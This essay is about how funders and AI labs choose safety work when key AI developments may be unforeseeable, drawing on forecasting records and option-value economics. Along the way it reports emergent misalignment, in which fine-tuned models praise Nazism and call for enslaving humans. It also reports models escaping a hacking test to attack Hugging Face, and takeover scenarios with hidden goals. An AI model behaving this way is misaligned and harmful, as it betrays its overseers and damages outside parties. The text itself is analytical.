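# Choosing AI safety work when the decisive developments may be unforeseeable

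## What makes an AI development unforeseeable, and what are the choices?

AI safety work is research, engineering and policy-making meant to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Much of it depends on funders, such as foundations, and on the laboratories that build the most capable systems. Both have to commit money and people before they know which dangers will matter. A research program can take years to produce anything useful, and by then AI systems may be quite different from the ones it was meant for.

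Planners usually write down some scenarios for how AI and the world around it might develop, then ask what would help in each. How well this works depends on the kind of ignorance they face. Forecasts settle some questions, but fewer when forecasters disagree, and they don't help with an event that nobody has thought to forecast.

### From known odds to possibilities on nobody's list

A casino has a complete list of outcomes and a reliable probability for each. AI researchers sometimes have this too, on a small scale. One example comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model a little further on a narrow set of examples. Some of these sets cause the model to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) counts such answers for three models, one each for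 medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside the training subject, with eight answers to each, the medical model gave a misaligned answer 360 times out of 1,344, or 26.8%. That rate is enough to set fair odds on how the medical model will answer a similar prompt, but it doesn't carry over to the finance model, whose rate was 34.5%.

Probabilities are disputed when people understand the question but give different numbers. In May and June 2026, for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median AI expert put the chance at 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) at 70%, and the general public at 35%. A planner could average these figures or decide whom to trust. The question is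 clear, and everyone should know the answer by 2051.

Some of the panel's other estimates depend on how fast AI progresses. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gives a 1% chance by 2050 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If progress is rapid, the figure is 5%. A planner who wants a single number therefore needs to know how likely rapid progress is. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, describe four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, but they assign no probabilities. Using information up to October 2025, they judged that the evidence could not rule out any of the four. Their range for 2030 ran from roughly the AI of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass human beings. AI has already moved past the bottom of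 that range, but most of the range remains possible.

This is deep uncertainty, in which people can list possible futures but cannot agree on how likely they are or how to model them. Disagreement about models matters as much as disagreement about likelihood. Under the definition in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), from the research organization RAND, people may also fail to agree on what an action would lead to. Two people might both expect progress to accelerate and still disagree about whether a tool for inspecting a model's internal workings would then help. Which futures to list is also partly a matter of judgment. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios under three speeds of progress, and it also covers whether AI will remain controllable, how widely people will use it and how far nations will cooperate.

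Unawareness is a different condition, in which some possibilities that matter have occurred to no one. Emergent misalignment was one such possibility until early 2025. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and no warning about it. They expected the model to write insecure code, but it also praised Nazi ideology and asserted that AIs should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% for the original model. The slides for Betley, Tan and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* have the heading "A coincidental discovery".

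Owain Evans, who worked on both papers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knows of no theory or argument that predicted the result, and that people in a small survey did not expect it either. The survey is weaker evidence, because asking people to predict a result puts the possibility in front of them. Their answers show that they thought it unlikely, which is a milder failure of foresight than never having thought of it. Either way, the effect was no longer unforeseen by October 2026, when researchers were measuring it to a decimal place.

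*Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, uses a broader notion of limited awareness. A person is aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering evidence or reflecting further, so even ordinary forgetfulness counts as limited awareness. The book's opening example is a conservationist in Australia who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and thinks of releasing a moth that may eat it. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus, and overlooks the possibility that it will turn to native plants and become a pest itself. When the moth was actually released in the 1920s, it destroyed the cactus without causing such problems, but some other biological controls in Australia ended badly, so a good result is poor evidence that the planner considered every possibility.

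An unlisted future is any future outside the scenarios that the planner has described. Wider reading will help only if somebody else has described it. Steele and Stefánsson point out that even when nobody has, a person can often predict that she will become aware of something, though not what it will be. Releasing a new species into an ecosystem or deploying a radically new technology is the sort of act that produces surprises.

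### Surprises of date, size, form and kind

People call a development "unforeseen" when they got very different things wrong about it, and what would have helped depends on which.

Sometimes only the date of a development is uncertain. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Someone who expects the event but can't predict the year can write the plan now and tie it to a trigger, an observable event after which people have agreed in advance to take a stated action. The main drawback is having to keep the plan up to date in the meantime.

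When the uncertainty is about size, the problem is already familiar and the question is how much it will grow. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the figure for 2022. The same panel's median expert expects losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. Preparing for this takes spare money, staff who can be called on, and systems that still work at four times the load, but no new ideas.

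A development can also arrive in a form that planners hadn't pictured. On June 12, 2026, two days after the panel's survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The forecasters had been thinking about government restrictions on AI, but this one came through export law and applied to models that had already been released, so it did not count under the rules of their question. A laboratory that had planned for a delayed launch would have found much of its plan irrelevant, because the urgent job was cutting off existing users. It is better to prepare for a task that several forms of a development would require, in this case restricting access to a model quickly for whatever reason.

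Surprises of kind are the hardest to deal with, because there is no existing plan to adapt. Betley and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is qualitatively different from the failures researchers had mostly worried about. In goal misgeneralization, a model learns a goal that works well in training but diverges from what people want elsewhere. In reward hacking, it cheats to get a high score. Emergent misalignment has no evident goal behind it, and the bad behavior appears across unrelated subjects. The ability to run good experiments on something unfamiliar helped. The team trained comparison models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for. Neither produced similar misbehavior, which suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself. The ability to run such experiments is an example of general capacity, meaning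 skills, tools and institutions that are useful in many scenarios rather than only one.

The line between form and kind is blurry and depends on how the list is worded. An entry that read "training goes wrong in some way that its designers did not intend" would have covered emergent misalignment, but a funder could have learned almost nothing from it about what to pay for. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes this trade-off in planning for climate change. Planners who divide the future into a few coarse categories can make more credible claims about the probability of each, but each category then includes conditions in which the same action has quite different results.

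### Four strategies and two kinds of chooser

*On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty* (Gutfraind, 2023) catalogs more than 110 strategies that people in other fields use to handle these problems, each in use in at least two fields. The project grew out of interviews with experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering, who relied on remarkably similar methods. Four strategies bear most directly on choosing AI safety work.

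One choice is to keep options open, by holding back money or avoiding commitments that are hard to undo, because better information may arrive. Economists use the term "option value" for the extra value an action has because it leaves later choices open.

Another choice is to look for a robust strategy, which does acceptably well across a wide range of futures but may not be the best in any of them. RAND researcher Lempert (2025) recommends robust solutions when experts and decision makers "are sure to be surprised".

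A chooser can also spread resources across approaches. This creates a portfolio, a set of projects that the chooser judges together by how their successes and failures combine.

The last option is to build rapid-response capacity by keeping staff, money, access and authority ready, so that people can act within days or weeks of a surprise.

An organization can divide its budget among all four. The right mix probably differs between a funder and a laboratory.

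A funder can usually wait, and can hold a reserve for emergencies, because money it does not spend this year is still there next year and it loses no customers by pausing. Its grants also add to what others fund, so a middling project that nobody else will fund may be a better use of the next dollar than an excellent one that already has enough money. But a funder acts only indirectly. It cannot retrain a model or take one out of service, and it often learns of a problem when everybody else does.

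If a laboratory stops for six months to study a danger, a competitor may release a similar system in the meantime, a risk that a foundation does not face when it waits. It is also hard for a laboratory to hold staff and computing power in reserve when the next model could use them. But a laboratory can study its own models and find problems that outsiders cannot see. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes models that Anthropic trained to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could measure dangerous capabilities. The models, which Anthropic was using internally and had not released, turned out to have some malicious tendencies that nobody at the company had intended.

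Laboratories also have incidents to handle. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes one from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models hacked the infrastructure around the test, got out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited. Unlike a funder, who could read about the incident and reconsider next year's grants, OpenAI had to deal with a breach at another company.

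### An invented example

Suppose a funder has $100 million and three candidate projects. Project A is aimed at scenario 1, project B is aimed at scenario 2, and project C builds general capacity. The table shows the benefit of spending the whole sum on each project, in arbitrary units, and the funder's guess at the probability of each future. The numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Unlisted future | Expected value |
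|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed probability | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Project A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Project B | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Project C (general capacity) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.8 |

The expected value of a project is its average benefit, with each future weighted by its probability. For project A that is 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2. A funder who trusts the guesses and wants the highest expected value picks A and accepts a 40% chance of getting almost nothing.

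The ranking can flip if the probabilities are disputed. An adviser who thinks scenario 2 is the most likely, and so swaps the 0.6 with the 0.2 beside it, gets 2.2 for project A and 6.2 for project B, while project C stays at 4.8. Under deep uncertainty, the funder has no set of probabilities that everyone will accept and has to choose based on the benefits alone, which are also open to argument.

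Unawareness is a more serious problem, and the table partly hides it. Helgeson notes that a table of this type assumes a person who has already thought of every action worth considering and every contingency that matters. The funder hasn't, which is why the table has a column for unlisted futures. But that column is only a placeholder, because nobody can work out the 0.2 at the top, or the 1, 1 and 4 below it, by studying futures that nobody has described. The case for project C depends most on the 4, which is a bet that general skills, tools and institutions keep most of their usefulness when something happens that no one planned for. Evidence for or against that bet has to come from cases where people prepared for one thing and got another.

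## How much of what mattered in AI was foreseen?

If forecasters usually see important developments coming, a funder has little reason to pay for general capacity instead of work on the developments they predict. Enough predictions about AI have now reached their target dates to check whether forecasters do. Most of the large errors concern how soon something would happen or how far it would go, and someone had usually anticipated the development itself. But forecasts are a biased sample because they leave out developments that no one thought of.

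### The record since 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament of 172 questions about threats to humanity. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the answers to the 38 questions that have been resolved so far. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and a fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

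| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on the same general progress in language models, so they weren't four separate surprises. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would give about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. However closely the results were linked, the chance of all four could be no higher than the chance of the least likely one, which was 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. Bad luck could just about explain the experts' record, but it is a poor explanation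 of the superforecasters'.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in green technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. A much larger study, of about a million forecasts on four platforms, found that on average events happened about as often as forecast, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). But Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew article *Research from Tel Aviv University*, reports that the forecasts were too high on technology and military conflict, and too low on elections. AI looks like an exception to the overestimates of technology, and a planner in 2022 would have had to know that in advance.

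Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of all forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still no better than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction, so a funder can't use that accuracy to decide whose view of catastrophe to trust.

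More recently, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and 97% in 2030. Most forecasters expected less. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to do, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours, and it reached that level in April.

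Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers considered extreme, also did well, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

Todd gives two reasons why his forecasts were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so very large gains can come right after a long period of tiny ones.

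This is one person's choice of questions, and three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within his stated range. He and most others were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament with prize money, done for the foundation Open Philanthropy, found a similar split. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. The distinction matters for safety work because some dangers depend on what a model can do and others on how widely people use it.

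### Does better forecasting shrink the problem?

AI systems now make forecasts themselves, and they have improved quickly. In tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI forecasting programs, called bots, answer some of the same questions as professional forecasters. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten leading bots with ten professionals on 99 questions. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots scored −1.25, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they scored −0.26 in the summer. That gap is too small to show which team was better, although four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

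The comparison between AI models and superforecasters is more contested. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports results from the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, replied with *Not So Fast*, which reports that language models have not equaled superforecasters in its client work, though the sample is small. *The copier line* notes that on some ForecastBench questions, forecasters can see the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. A bot that does well by staying close to a market price is little help on questions that have no market, including much of what a safety funder wants to know.

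Even so, cheap forecasts are useful. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A foundation can now put the same hundred questions to a bot every month and look into any answer that changes. This should reduce errors about the next few months. A typical question in the spring tournament was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter.

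It has helped less with AI itself. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, the best human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, and AI seems to have solved one in September. Some experts doubt that there is anything to explain, since a 5% event should happen one time in 20. But forecasters keep missing in the same direction, by underestimating AI progress. One possible cause is putting extra weight on the status quo, which Metaculus recommends in the instructions for its own bots because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sound on most subjects, as the success of the no-change rule in 2022 suggests, but it works badly in a field where a benchmark score can go from 40% to 94% in nine months.

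A funder's questions are also harder than the ones in these tournaments. A funder needs to predict not just whether a danger will appear by 2028, but whether paying for certain research would reduce it, which is a conditional question about cause and effect. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions in tests about a year earlier.

Forecasting also requires someone to write the question. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, argues that forecasting works best with clear definitions, which take a lot of work to produce for AI. Several overlapping questions can stand in for a fuzzy idea, but this takes even more work, and someone must already have the idea.

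### Four developments and what people missed

**Chat assistants.** Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a machine could pass for human in at least 30% of five-minute typed conversations. In 2016, three years before OpenAI released its early language model GPT-2, Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would be able to do tasks such as writing high-school essays. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews their answers. Experts were therefore forecasting some of ChatGPT's abilities well before it came out in November 2022.

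Many people were wrong about the form AI would take. *Big Picture AI Safety* is a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. One of them, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people had expected the first generally intelligent system to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. AlphaGo chose moves in order to win a game, whereas a chat assistant starts as a model that predicts text and picks up a great deal of human knowledge and habit in the process. The mistake mattered to anyone whose safety research assumed a system more like AlphaGo.

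**Models that reason at length.** In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Some interviewees had anticipated parts of this too. Seven of the experts expected human-level AI to be a language model with some changes, among them better reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI built its reasoning models roughly that way. Another interviewee, Ryan Greenblatt, thought that models might need to reason in something other than words, but the new models made a lot of progress using only words.

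In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The size of the jump was a surprise, since the score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*. Forecasters who knew about o3 raised their numbers, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the final median for the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 points too low. Reasoning models also weakened rules based on the computing power used to train a model, since these models gain from using more of it on each answer.

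**Famous mathematical problems.** In September 2026, AI apparently solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In December 2024, a survey had asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a problem of this caliber. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes solution could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

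The researchers predicted the right event but were off by 28 years. They had little evidence to draw on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the interviewer notes that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems, and the forecaster replies that the question hadn't felt harder than others. Todd had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making real discoveries. Richard Ngo's comment in *Big Picture AI Safety* holds up better. He thought AI would publish theoretical physics papers before it could work on its own for a month. He gave no date, but a planner can still use a predicted order of events by starting work on the later event when the earlier one happens.

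**Agents acting together without permission.** An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs, as well as producing text. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, a story in which a capable agent with the wrong goals takes control of the world. In some versions, the agent hides those goals until it is ready. Adam Gleave argued that an AI no more capable than himself could be a serious risk if it could copy itself and run cheaply, which would amount to many agents with a common purpose.

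The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a far smaller event, and it can be explained without any plan to take over the world. Earlier that year, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked its panel about catastrophes, major harm events and financial losses from cybercrime. None of these topics is specific to agents that break out of a test, so we can learn little from the answers about whether anyone expected the attack.

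| Development | Date | Size | Form | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | Turing about two decades too early | No clear forecast to score | Missed by many, who expected something like AlphaGo | Foreseen |
| Models that reason at length | FrontierMath median beaten a year early | Missed: 2% to 24% in one step | Partly foreseen | Foreseen |
| Famous mathematical problems | Missed by 28 years at the survey median | Missed: hundreds of problems within weeks | Roughly as expected | Foreseen |
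| Agents acting without permission | No date to score | Much smaller than the feared takeover | Missed: a hacking test that spread to another company | Foreseen |

### Hindsight and selective memory

The last column may be too generous. A vague prediction looks more exact once people know what happened, and Turing can be counted as having foreseen ChatGPT or as having been wrong by two decades. *2025 in AI predictions* collects statements by named people, some much easier to check than others. Anthony Aguirre said that humanity had a year or two left to decide whether to replace itself with machines, and it is hard to imagine what would show this to be false. The journalist Kevin Roose expected some AI company to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that it had built artificial general intelligence. That can be checked, though it tests what companies announce rather than what their systems can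 do. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a better method. Its author named ten specific tasks, gave AI about an 80% chance of doing five of them by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the other five, and checked on them in August.

A stricter standard judges a prediction by what a reader could have done with it at the time. Gleave's remark was a reason to study whether models can copy themselves, but it gave OpenAI no particular reason to worry that a test of hacking skill would end in an attack on Hugging Face. By this standard, the danger from agents was only half foreseen, and someone could fairly move part of it into the column for kind.

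Someone usually makes the right forecast, but it is hard to tell in advance who that will be. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics, one of very few people to do so according to Todd. The AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". A funder reading Schmidt at the time would have needed a reason to believe him rather than 1,000 published researchers. Company leaders, whose good record became visible only afterward, had seen unreleased models but were also raising money, so a funder had reason both to listen to them and to discount what they said.

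The opposite worry is that people remember the shocks and forget the years when nothing unexpected happened. The 2022 tournament is a good check on this because the institute chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, then also counted the ones with unsurprising results. The rule of predicting no change did well overall, so surprises were not the norm, but the full count still includes the misses on AI benchmarks.

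No such check exists for the four developments in the table. They were chosen because they are famous, which probably makes foresight look better than it was, since a development tends to become famous when people have imagined it for decades and then watch it arrive. Emergent misalignment is easy to leave out because most people have never heard of it. Tournaments also leave out unforeseen developments, because nobody can write a question about an event that nobody has imagined, so the miss is never counted. The record is therefore good evidence that people misjudge dates and sizes, but almost no evidence about how often they miss a whole kind of development.

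### What each error calls for

Suppose a funder in 2024 believed the survey's date of 2054 and wanted to finish a ten-year research program before AI could do original mathematics. The program would have started in 2044, 18 years after the event. Moving every forecast date earlier would be a crude remedy, and the forecasts for carbon capture show that it can fail. It works better to start the work when AI reaches a trigger, such as a chosen score on FrontierMath, and to make new forecasts often. The one-year forecasts for 2025 were fairly good once people had seen o3, while the long-range forecasts were off by decades. A long-range date is therefore a weak reason to postpone work that takes years, unless the funder could speed the work up later.

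Forecasts can also change without anyone having learned much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys on general AI fell from 2061, in a survey published in 2018, to 2047 in one from 2023. The researchers surveyed may have responded to progress, but they may also have followed an old habit of placing the event 15 to 25 years away, since 2047 was 24 years from the 2023 survey. A funder should ask what evidence changed the forecast before reallocating any money.

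When forecasts may be wrong about the size of a development, the high end of the range is the most useful part to look at. If hundreds of mathematical results can arrive within weeks, so might hundreds of software vulnerabilities, and a team that can examine ten a month needs a way to add people and computing power quickly.

None of this helps with an error of kind, where there is no forecast to update and no threshold to watch. Funders have to support people who might notice something odd and are free to follow it up, including researchers who run experiments without a particular danger in mind and staff who read through records of what models do. This spending is hard to defend at an annual review, because a year without findings looks the same whether there was nothing to find or they missed it.

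## When is it better to keep options open than to act now?

If nobody can say which danger will matter, a funder may prefer to keep the money and decide later. Economists worked out when waiting is better by studying land development. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that someone deciding whether to develop a natural area should be more cautious if development is permanent and they will learn more about its effects later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

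### Where option value comes from

In *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) reduces the problem to two periods. The owner of a piece of land can develop it now, or leave it alone and decide again in the second period. Development is permanent. By the start of the second period, the owner will know how much each use of the land is worth.

A careless owner values the undeveloped land by working out the average benefit of each use and taking the higher average. But the owner will see the facts before choosing, so the right figure is the average of whichever benefit turns out to be higher. The difference between the two figures is the option value:

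option value = E[max(developed, preserved)] − max(E[developed], E[preserved])

Here E means the average over all possible futures, weighted by probability. The result is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk. It is zero if the same use would be best whatever the owner learned.

In their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck apply this kind of reasoning to firms. Fisher illustrates their model with a factory that makes one widget per period. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the factory costs $1,000 and the widget sells for $100 this year. From next year the price will be either $150 or $50 forever, with equal odds. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so the expected profit from building now is $100. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, its expected profit is about $295 in today's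 money. The option to wait is therefore worth about $195, which the firm gives up by building now.

Fisher shows that the land model and the factory model are mathematically equivalent. Postponing has value only because the firm learns something by waiting and can still act on what it learns. So waiting is valuable only when the choice is hard to reverse, useful information is still to come, and it will arrive in time. In such cases, Bernanke (1980) argues in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring is greater than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

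How hard a choice is to reverse depends on what the money buys. An OECD discussion of cost-benefit analysis gives the example of fishing fleets, which are hard to convert to another use. Computing power is at the other extreme, because researchers can use the same chips to study a different danger next month. Most safety grants fall in between, because the funder can't get back the salaries it has paid, but the people it funds may be able to change subject.

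### The cost of delay in the invented example

In the invented example, putting all $100 million into project A now has an expected value of 6.2. A funder who waits to see which future arrives can choose project A in scenario 1, B in scenario 2 and C otherwise. With the same guessed probabilities, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The option value is 8.8 − 6.2 = 2.6.

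The funder could do even better if someone can design a new project that fits the unlisted future as well as project A fits scenario 1. The 4 would then become a 10, and the total would rise to 10.

These figures assume that waiting does not reduce the benefit, but some will be lost because the work starts later. Waiting beats funding project A now only if more than 6.2 ÷ 8.8, or about 70%, of the benefit remains after the delay. If a fitting new project can be found, the threshold is 62%. The table adds two variations.

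| Version of the example | Best choice now | Value of waiting, before delay costs | Share of benefit that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Project A, 6.2 | 8.8 | 70% |
| A fitting project exists for the unlisted future | Project A, 6.2 | 10 | 62% |
| Scenarios 1 and 2 are equally likely, at 0.4 each | Project C, 4.8 | 8.8 | 55% |
| The funder can move half the money later | Project A, 7.5 | 8.8 | 85% |

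Waiting is worth more when the odds are even, because no early choice is very good. It is worth less when the funder can change course, as in the last row, where the funder backs project A at once and moves $50 million to whichever project fits if A turns out to be a mistake. A funder can therefore get some of the benefit of waiting, without the delay, by making grants with a break clause or funding a team willing to switch subjects.

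If each year of delay destroys 10% of the remaining benefit, the original funder can wait a little over three years before waiting becomes the worse choice. If each year destroys 30%, the limit is about one year. The 70% can also be the minimum chance that the warning comes in time. If a late warning would make the money useless, a funder who thinks the chance of a late warning is above 30% should back project A now.

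The example also assumes, as Fisher's model does, that funders will learn which future is coming without spending anything. They will learn some things about AI this way, such as what the next model can do. But nobody would have learned about emergent misalignment without running experiments. If a $10 million study could determine which future was coming, the other $90 million would be worth about 7.9, well above 6.2, assuming that benefits are proportional to spending. A funder who waits without paying for research may make the same guess a few years later.

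### Which work is worth doing early

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written by the philosopher Toby Ord in July 2014, asks the same question about people's working time. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The main reason he gives for leaving work until later is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what it will look like or how to deal with it. Someone could spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that a different part of AI mattered more or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway.

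Four considerations favor early work. The first is course setting. If a field is moving in the wrong direction, it is better to find out before it has trained hundreds of specialists. The second is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or running an organization better, which brings benefits for longer if it comes sooner. The third is growth, which means using labor now to obtain more later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thinks an early hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of later work. The fourth is serial depth, which matters because some research has to happen in stages, each depending on the one before, and extra people can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this one, since the examples from business covered a couple of years at most.

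Ord concluded that specific research done at that time could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much value. These rough judgments depended on how long people had. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. He recommended about a decade of work on direction, skills and growth, followed by more research on particular risks.

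That decade ended in 2024 on Ord's schedule, and faster progress in AI strengthens the case for moving on to specific research. A field that grows by 20% a year reaches about six times its original size after ten years, but only 1.7 times after three. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. A funder in 2026 therefore has weaker reasons than Ord had to put off such research, but still has some, because the systems of 2029 may surprise everyone.

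Even in 2014, Ord made exceptions for early research that helps people decide whether a risk is real or makes the subject credible enough to attract academics. He counted these as course setting and growth. So whether work helps only if a particular guess is right, or also improves later decisions, matters more than whether it is research or preparation.

### Money, capacity and society's own choices

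"Keeping options open" can refer to three different policies, which sometimes conflict.

Saving money leaves a funder free to buy almost anything later, but in AI safety the value of much of that money depends on how AI companies perform. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by Alexander Berger, head of the foundation Coefficient Giving, that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since done so, but Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI labs are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted asked Claude, which answered 10%, and would have guessed higher.

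Such a crash might matter less than it seems, since slower AI progress would probably make safety funding less urgent. But Chen also mentions that a government could shut down Anthropic in favor of a competitor's system. Safety funders could then lose much of their wealth while the danger remained. A fund that wants to keep its options open therefore has some reason to hold assets that don't rise and fall with AI companies.

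General capacity costs money up front, but Ord argues that political influence and committed supporters, like money, can later serve whatever turns out to matter most. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in outside investigators, including the nonprofit Redwood Research, which already had funding from Coefficient Giving. A foundation with cash but no such group would have had to find or assemble one first. But capacity is harder to take back than cash if it turns out to do harm.

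The third policy is to preserve choices for society. In *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect that AI able to speed up research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years. Governments and companies would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. A foundation's savings do little to keep those decisions open. For example, once a developer has published the files needed to run a model, nobody can recall every copy.

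Preserving society's choices usually requires funders to spend their own money. Alexander (2026) writes in *Against SURA* that a global pause in AI development would benefit from technology to verify that every country was complying. If nobody pays for that technology before governments want a pause, they may be unable to choose one. A funder who holds back $100 million until there is proof that a treaty is coming can still spend the money on something else, but the delay may prevent the treaty.

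### Why waiting may cost more than the models suggest

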